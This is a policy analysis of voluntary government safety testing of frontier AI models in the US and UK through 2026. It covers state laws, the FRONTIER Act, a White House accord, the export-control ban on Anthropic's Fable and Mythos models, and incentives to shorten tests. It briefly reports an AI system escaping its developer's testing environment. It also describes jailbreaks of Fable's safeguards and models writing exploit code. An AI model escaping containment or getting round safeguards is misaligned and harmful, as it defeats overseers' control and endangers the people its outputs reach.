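Supporters of the view can answer that the threat of binding rules remained but had moved back to the states. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. By March 2026 four states had laws governing private companies' use of AI, according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026), though not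 all of them concern frontier models.

### Testing in exchange for relief from state laws

OpenAI has openly proposed trading access for lighter regulation. In March 2025, in its suggestions for the White House's AI Action Plan, it asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. That August it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency, as OpenAI had done a year earlier.

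This is much better evidence than a coincidence of dates, because the company said what it wanted in return, and it would have had no need to mention state laws if it cared only about finding flaws. This also helps explain OpenAI's call for a better-funded US center, since few state lawmakers would give up their own rules in favor of an office with $10 million a year.

It is hard to tell how much the testing has helped, because the Trump administration was fighting state laws for its own reasons. In December 2025 the president signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and told officials to prepare recommendations for a uniform federal policy, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The administration's four-page framework of March 2026 was meant to supersede state laws.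 Developers could have expected much of this help even if they had never let the center test a model.

The industry also resisted when the government asked for more voluntary cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts that Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version of the June 2026 order in late May. After objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser, Trump delayed signing and the period shrank to 30 days. In Segerson and Miceli's model, this happens when the threat of legislation is weak. The government can get some cooperation, but if it asks for much more, companies would rather risk Congress passing a law.

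The theory explains Britain less well. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a bill that would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Developers that already honored those agreements would have lost little except the option to withdraw. The government repeatedly put the bill off. Continued access to models may have made the delay easier to defend, but ministers also wanted American investment and good relations with Trump.

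### The FRONTIER Act and the cost of likely rules

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have written the US center into law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That is ten times the center's current budget.

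The draft came close to the bargain OpenAI had proposed, and critics attacked it for that. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained to Gizmodo that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). A state law sets a minimum that other states can exceed, but a federal law of this kind would stop states from setting stricter rules.

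On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on part of the draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

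The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts frontier developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following the plan.

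Private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess very large developers. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. An organization could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

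Most of this would cost the leading companies far less than the $2 billion in the invented example, because they already publish risk plans and hire outside evaluators. They might also save money if one federal law replaced several state ones. If a law would leave a developer better off, *C* is negative and the developer has no reason to prevent it. The developer might even cooperate with the US center to help the law pass.

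The view therefore applies only to rules that developers would find burdensome, above all those that let officials delay or stop a release. One such provision, in the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Developers might reasonably expect officials to use that power rarely, and even less often if the government had already tested their models.

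Congress was moving slowly on AI legislation. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The September 2026 accord

The pressure rose that September after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On September 15, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

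The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

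Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks announced the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

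This episode best fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory. After a series of frightening incidents, lawmakers from both parties wanted to act, and the companies promised, in a document that may never become law, to restrain themselves. But the administration wanted to avoid regulation at least as much as the companies did, so it isn't clear which of them was heading off the lawmakers.

If developers cooperated to quiet the demand for a law, they didn't succeed for long. On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles for AI legislation, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

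The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to some, a month after Democrats won both houses of Congress. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). When the new Congress takes office in January, the companies will be able to show that they have hired auditors, but they may not yet have any findings to share.

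The accord is weaker evidence about government testing. A company can satisfy the third layer by hiring a private auditor, without giving the US center or the UK institute anything. If the US government accepts that as enough, a developer that mainly wants to avoid laws has less reason to give a government early access than it had before the accord.

### Developers that ask for binding rules

Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing and for a law that would let the government block a dangerous release. If developers allowed testing to avoid being forced to, we would not expect any of them to ask for mandatory testing.

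OpenAI's position has moved in the other direction. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In 2023 a licensing law was a distant prospect, and supporting one earned goodwill. By 2025 OpenAI had more to lose from such a law, and the new administration did not want one. Altman may also have changed his mind about the risks, but the economic theory predicts much the same shift.

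Critics such as Sacks have an explanation for Anthropic's requests too. In October 2025 he accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would hurt its competitors. Regulation can have that effect. Suppose a law required every developer to do $100 million worth of testing a year. A company that already spends $80 million would pay another $20 million, while one that spends $10 million would pay another $90 million, so the company that already tests more could gain on its rivals by supporting the law.

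This explains support for mandatory testing better than it explains support for a power to block releases. Officials would use that power mainly on the most capable models, some of which Anthropic builds. It would rarely affect a smaller rival with a weaker model. A company looking for an advantage would do better to ask for paperwork it already does than for a power that could keep its best product off the market.

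Anthropic can look responsible without giving anything up by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. But it also endorsed SB 53, which passed and now binds it, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. That isn't much money for Anthropic, but its position also made it powerful enemies in an administration that could hurt it.

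Anthropic might also prefer a clear law to officials' discretion. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could use export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. A law with written criteria and a right of appeal could be milder, though this can't explain Anthropic's earlier support for regulation.

Anthropic probably means what it says, at least partly. If so, a desire to head off rules doesn't explain its cooperation well, even if it explains OpenAI's. The two companies want different things from lawmakers, yet they signed agreements with the US center on the same day and gave government testers similar access in 2025. This suggests they share a reason for cooperating that has little to do with avoiding regulation.

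### What a government test is worth to customers, investors and courts

Every developer needs trust, which could give them a shared reason to cooperate. At the signing of the accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the same gathering that "safety is how trust is earned."

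A bank that wants to use a new model can't easily find out whether criminals could use it to harm the bank's customers. The developer's assurances don't help much, because every developer gives them. A government tester has no product to sell and usually no reason to flatter the developer, so even a short statement that it examined the model could reassure the bank's risk officers. They would learn more from the test results, but many buyers just want to show that they asked about the risks.

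Investors have similar worries about much larger sums. In September 2026 a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share listing set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Basu noted that it also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman put off OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At a value of $2 trillion, a 0.01% change in what investors would pay is worth $200 million, more than twice the cost of testing in the invented example. There is no public evidence that government testing has moved either company's valuation, and investors may care far more about revenue. But an effect too small to detect could still easily cover the cost of testing.

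A government test could help or hurt a developer in court. If someone used a model to cause harm and the victims sued for negligence, the fact that the developer had let government specialists attack the model before launch would be useful evidence that it had taken reasonable care. But the victims' lawyers would ask for the testers' report. If the report described the weakness that the attacker used, and the developer had launched anyway, the developer would be worse off than if it had never known about the weakness.

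Critics are the hardest audience to win over, because many of them want a law and see voluntary testing as a way to avoid one. Their response also depends on what they can read about the tests. The US center no longer publishes its findings, so a developer that wants credit for its American tests has to describe them itself, usually in a system card. This is a problem for the trust explanation, because a company that mainly wanted public approval would get more of it from the UK institute, which publishes much more. It would have little reason to give the US center more than it gives the UK institute.

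### The objection that testing is an undeserved seal of approval

Neither government body certifies models as safe or sets a passing score, and a developer can release a model whatever the testers find. The UK institute has described itself from the start as a testing body, not a regulator. But few people know this, and "tested by the government before release" sounds like approval.

Suppose two developers send their models to the UK institute. The testers need three weeks to break one model's safeguards and 20 minutes to break the other's. Both developers can truthfully announce that the institute tested their models. Unless someone publishes the results, customers can't tell from the announcements which model is safer, and the careless developer gains more from the publicity. Responsible Care had the same problem, because dirtier companies had the most to gain from a good reputation.

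The companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of how far to trust their announcements. Wang and colleagues examined all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, shared information with government, or had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

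The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. All six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its owner's monitoring. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero, so the other five averaged only a little over 50%.

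These scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company might protect its weights very well and publish nothing about it, because the details could help thieves. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Large companies also publish more documents, which probably raised their scores. And the study can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. OpenAI, for example, would presumably have tested its models anyway.

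Even so, the low scores are a warning about promises that nobody checks. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress, and every company that signed got the same good publicity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats voluntary commitments as what actually governs the most capable AI systems, which makes the lack of checking more serious. Pre-deployment access is easier to check, because the government at least knows whether it received the model.

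The public usually doesn't know how long the testers had or what they could see. A developer that wanted only the seal of approval could therefore keep sending models but give the testers less time and shallower access, because a line about testing in the system card looks much the same after three days of testing as after eight.

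## The view that cooperation is voluntary only in name

The US center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides when a company needs a license to supply American technology to foreigners. A developer that turns away the center's testers is therefore refusing a department that could cut off its foreign customers.

Some critics conclude that the testing is voluntary only in name. Their argument runs roughly like this:

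1. The government that asks for access also controls export licenses, federal contracts and security designations that can shut a company out of government work.
2. Developers know this.
3. If a developer refuses a request, officials might use one of these powers against it. The damage could be so much greater than the cost of testing that even a small risk isn't worth taking.
4. A developer in that position isn't choosing freely, whatever its agreement says.

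The first premise is plainly true, and the second is hard to doubt after June 2026. The third has the least evidence, because there is no well-documented case of US officials punishing a developer for declining a test. But even a small risk could justify accepting a test. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion after its latest funding round. An official action that took 1% off that would cost its owners $9.65 billion. If testing costs $80 million, as in the invented example about binding rules, accepting it would be worthwhile even if refusing raised the chance of such an action by only one percentage point.

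The conclusion depends on what counts as a free choice. Companies often act because they fear the consequences of not acting, as when they match a rival's prices, and people don't usually call those choices forced. The complaint here is the narrower one that officials could take a power that Congress gave them for one purpose and use it to get something that Congress never required companies to give.

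### Goodwill and fear of retaliation

Most companies try to stay on good terms with their regulators, and this is usually innocent. A company that answers questions promptly and admits its mistakes can expect quicker replies, and the benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong. For example, companies that joined 33/50, the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary program to cut toxic chemical releases, got fewer inspections. A company that doesn't make the effort still gets ordinary treatment.

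A company that fears retaliation expects the government to treat it worse than usual if it refuses testing. Officials might delay a license, cancel a contract, or act on a security problem they would have overlooked at a friendlier company. These powers may have nothing to do with AI testing.

Suppose a developer declines to send the US center its next model, and its next export license then takes 90 days. If licenses normally take 90 days and cooperative companies get theirs in 30, the developer has only lost a favor. If everyone normally waits 30 days, officials have probably punished it. An outsider would have to know the normal wait to tell which happened, and even the developer might not know. Frontier AI hardly has a normal wait, because there are so few leading developers and nearly all of them cooperate.

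Nobody has to make a threat in either case. The company agrees to the request, and its press release thanks the government.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

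Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, he mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

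On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, warning of criminal and civil penalties. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

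The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix a problem. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic was willing to repair the safeguards but not to take Fable down while it did so.

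Anthropic also disputed the grounds for the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company described the jailbreak as narrow, saying it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic wants a law that would let officials block dangerous releases, but it objected that this order had not followed a fair or transparent process.

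Anthropic later tested its claim on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

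The government restored access in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable remained under the original controls and that Lutnick kept the right to change the terms. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

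### Who raised the concern, and what testing came first

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the best source on what triggered the directive, confirms that it followed the government's discovery of Amazon's report. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had a lot to lose from a ban, though Jassy may not have expected one.

Some early coverage pointed to the UK institute instead. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote that his colleagues had, within a few hours, built a jailbreak that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task. He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). There is no good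 evidence that this finding led to the directive. Anthropic's defense still looks a little selective, because the company stressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but left out how far the British team had got.

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Officials had been uneasy about this for weeks. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the NSA was pushing for emergency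 export controls before Fable's launch.

Both governments had tested Fable before that launch. Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had repeatedly notified the government of the release date and that the government had not objected.

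The directive therefore did not punish a developer for refusing to be tested. Anthropic had given the government the access it wanted, and the government banned its models anyway. This is some evidence against the third premise. It also suggests that cooperating gives a developer little protection, since Fable was banned after one phone call despite several weeks of government red-teaming.

Other developers could still have drawn a different lesson. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the directive was in practice a licensing system, and that companies "will not screw with the White House" from now on. An administration official said that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration.

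### Whether early access was part of the settlement

The documents support a weaker claim than the one in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, which presented wider early access for the US government as something Anthropic had offered to get the controls lifted.

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 names three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The list doesn't mention early access, although "protocols" for future releases could easily include it.

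Anthropic's own post from the same day promises expanded early access. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the government would get the model and its safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic would also assign staff to work alongside the evaluators and supply computing power for their research. But it described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not say which were new.

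Anthropic offered the US government more access just as it was getting its models back, but no published document shows that the government demanded it. The government may not have needed to, because Lutnick's letter gives Anthropic good reason to do more than it requires. The letter allows the department to bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". It sets no criteria for that decision and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

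The US center also played a part in the settlement. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The center tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness had led to the ban.

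### The legal basis and the doubts about it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a tool it had mostly applied to advanced computer chips. Such a letter privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. That makes it an odd basis for an order that also applied to Canadians.

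The bigger question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. If Anthropic gave a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of Fable's weights, the rule would probably apply. But ordinary users never receive the weights; they send questions to a server and get answers back.

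The department's past positions give it little support here. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

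The government could point out that foreign companies can use a model's outputs to train a similar model of their own, so access may eventually give away much of the technology. It could also argue that an output might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

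These doubts were of limited use to Anthropic, because an official power can frighten a company even if a court would eventually strike it down. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, but even a fast court case can take months. In the meantime, Anthropic's best models were off the market, just after it had filed to go public.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, less than two weeks after the directive, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the federal government had asked it to. The Information, which reported these remarks, called such releases a "new normal" after the administration's showdown with Anthropic.

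The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy made the request, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) noted that the government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI began the limited release on June 26 but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company said it was complying because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, while officials worked out the framework that the June order had called for.

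Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. Fortune (2026) described the partners as customers the government had approved. The difference matters because a company that only reports its customers to officials still decides who they are.

The US center then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. By July 8 the government had cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released it the next day.

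This is the clearest public example of informal pressure, because OpenAI said openly that it did not want to do what officials asked, yet did it without a legal order. But the officials were asking it to delay sales, and it had already been giving the center unreleased models for almost two years. It could value the testing while resenting the delay. Still, the episode may have changed what the testing meant. With both Fable and GPT-5.6, the center tested the model shortly before the government let the company sell it freely, so developers could reasonably start to see such a test as a step toward permission.

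### Whether the directive was retaliation

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the government was acting on a grudge. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

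Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and officials had other reasons to act. One official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

The White House also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though Altman was on much better terms with the administration and had sat beside Trump at a summit in France the week before. It had no reason to do that if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before launch, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and then a threat of prosecution. Some of that difference may come from timing, since Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, and some probably comes from Anthropic's worse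 relations with the White House.

Other developers have reason to keep the government well informed about their next models, whether officials punished Anthropic out of spite or acted out of real fear. If the motive was spite, it is dangerous to anger officials. If it was fear, a developer might still lose its best product in an afternoon because of a report it had no chance to answer.

### Replies to the argument

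The June order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. This is the weakest reply, because the Commerce Department issued its directive only ten days later, under a different law. Spencer Fane concluded that such directives, backed by criminal penalties, make the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". In the article by 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance, in which a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. Her claim covers only those models, and developers of other models presumably have more freedom.

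A better reply is that fear of something like the June directive can't explain how the arrangement began. Developers signed their first agreements with the US center almost two years before anyone used export law against an AI model. The UK institute got access even earlier, and Britain has no comparable power over an American company's sales.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed before the directive, in May 2026, but their agreements are weaker evidence. The Pentagon had already acted against Anthropic by then. Axios noted that the center announced the new agreements one day after reports that the White House was considering clearing models in advance. The center had also renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. Even a company that signed freely can later find it risky to withdraw.

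The last reply is that some developers have stayed out. In late June 2026 Meta still had no testing agreement, while five of its rivals did, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta had released a major model, Muse Spark, in April, and there is no public sign that the government penalized it for the delay. But its spokesperson said it expected to sign soon. In August Meta attended the White House briefing on the new framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Meta's case shows that a developer can delay without obvious harm, but not that it can refuse.

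Smaller companies may stay out of the August framework too. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies that missed the briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the terms. If so, their absence would be weak evidence about whether companies can safely refuse.

### What would separate consent from pressure

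The most useful evidence would be a refusal that brought no penalty. A leading developer would have to decline a clear request to test a powerful model, then keep getting licenses and contracts on the same terms for long enough that officials had real chances to retaliate. The developer would also need something to lose, since a startup with no government customers and few foreign ones could refuse with little risk.

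A penalty after a refusal would be harder to interpret, because officials can nearly always cite a security reason, and sometimes it will be the real one. It would help to know how they treated a cooperative rival whose model had the same flaw. Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5.5 was close to this comparison, but Anthropic had not refused to be tested.

The companies' public criticism suggests they had some freedom. Anthropic attacked the directive within hours, and OpenAI objected to its limited release on the day it began. But both companies complied while complaining, and publishing a critical blog post is much less risky than refusing a White House request. Executives' statements to their staff or lawyers would be better evidence. The closest so far are Altman's reported remarks, in which he presented compliance as the quickest way to get the model to everyone.

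Outsiders can also compare what developers give to different governments. If developers cooperate out of fear, they should favor the government that can hurt them more, even if the other one's testers are just as good. In its June 30 post, Anthropic promised expanded access to the US government but not to the UK institute, even though the British team had just made real progress against Fable's safeguards. That fits the fear explanation, but the post was about the end of a dispute with Washington, so Anthropic had little reason to mention Britain.

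A change in the government's powers would be a stronger test. A court might rule that using a model over the internet is not an export, or Congress might write clear criteria for blocking a release and give developers a right of appeal. If developers then sent the US center fewer models, or sent them later, they had probably been cooperating out of fear. If they carried on as before, they had probably been cooperating for other reasons.

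## Whether competition would make developers cut testing

Even a developer that values government testing, or is afraid to refuse it, has to fit the tests into its launch schedule. A week's delay can matter much more when a competitor is about to release a better model than in a quiet month.

### What a delay costs

Government testers need a nearly finished model, because results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. A nearly finished model usually exists only in the last few weeks before launch, so testing can delay the launch if the developer waits for the results or has to fix a flaw and let the testers try again.

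Starting earlier doesn't fully solve this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can change a lot during the 20 business days that the European code suggests, so the testers may have examined something quite different from what the developer releases. To give them both plenty of time and the final version, a developer has to hold back a finished product.

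Suppose a new model would bring its developer an extra $20 million a day in sales. A 30-day wait would cost $600 million. But the developer needs some of that time for its own checks anyway, and if the government tests run alongside them, they may add only three days, or $60 million. Staff and preparation would add another $20 million, bringing the total to the $80 million assumed in the earlier example about binding rules. The true loss would be somewhat smaller, because the $60 million is lost sales, not lost profit.

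If a rival launches a comparable model at the start of those three days, some customers who would have waited will sign up with the rival instead, and some of them will never come back. If the lost business is worth $100 million, the same delay costs $160 million. The $100 million may be too high for an ordinary launch, since big customers take months to choose a supplier and often use several, but a developer doesn't know in advance which launches will be ordinary.

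### The choice facing two rivals

Suppose two developers are ready to launch similar models on the same day. Testing is worth $120 million to each of them, in better safeguards and customers' trust, which leaves $40 million after the $80 million cost. If only one of them tests, it launches three days late and loses $100 million of business to the other:

| | The rival tests | The rival skips testing |
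|---|---|---|
| This developer tests | gains $40 million | loses $60 million |
| This developer skips testing | gains $100 million | gains nothing |

Whatever its rival does, a developer is $60 million better off skipping the tests. If both skip, neither gains anything, although each would have gained $40 million if both had tested. They skip only because a developer that tested alone would let its rival reach customers first. Neither is relying on the other's tests, since each would keep the whole benefit of its own.

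With a common waiting period, both developers would test. If both have to wait three days whether or not they test, skipping no longer gets either to market sooner. A developer that skips loses $60 million to the wait and gains nothing, while one that tests still comes out $40 million ahead. The June 2026 executive order doesn't impose such a wait, since its 30 days are a limit on voluntary access. The leading companies could agree on a wait among themselves, but competition authorities might object to rivals coordinating their launch dates.

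A shorter test can also solve the developers' problem. Suppose they cut the delay to one day, and the test is then worth only $80 million because the testers find less. It costs $40 million ($20 million for the delay and $20 million for staff), which leaves $40 million, as before. A rival that skips the test can now take only about a third as much business, or $33 million, so each developer does better by testing, whatever the other does. Both companies end up as well off as with the longer tests, but some people are harmed by flaws that two more days of testing would have uncovered.

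Rivals also face this choice at every launch. A developer that skips testing once gains an extra $60 million, but if its rival responds by always skipping, it gives up $40 million at each later launch and is worse off overall after two of them. That threat could keep both testing, but only if each can see what the other is doing. An announced withdrawal would be obvious to everyone, but a developer could shorten its tests with hardly any outsider noticing.

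### The 2025 reports about OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, while OpenAI competed with Google, Meta and xAI. Some of GPT-4's worrying abilities came to light only after two months of testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), so a one-week test would probably have missed them.

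OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly final models. Automation can save time, but mostly on tests that somebody has already designed. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers given three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't develop new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

Most of the sources were anonymous, but METR, the nonprofit evaluator, complained publicly. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance from the model.

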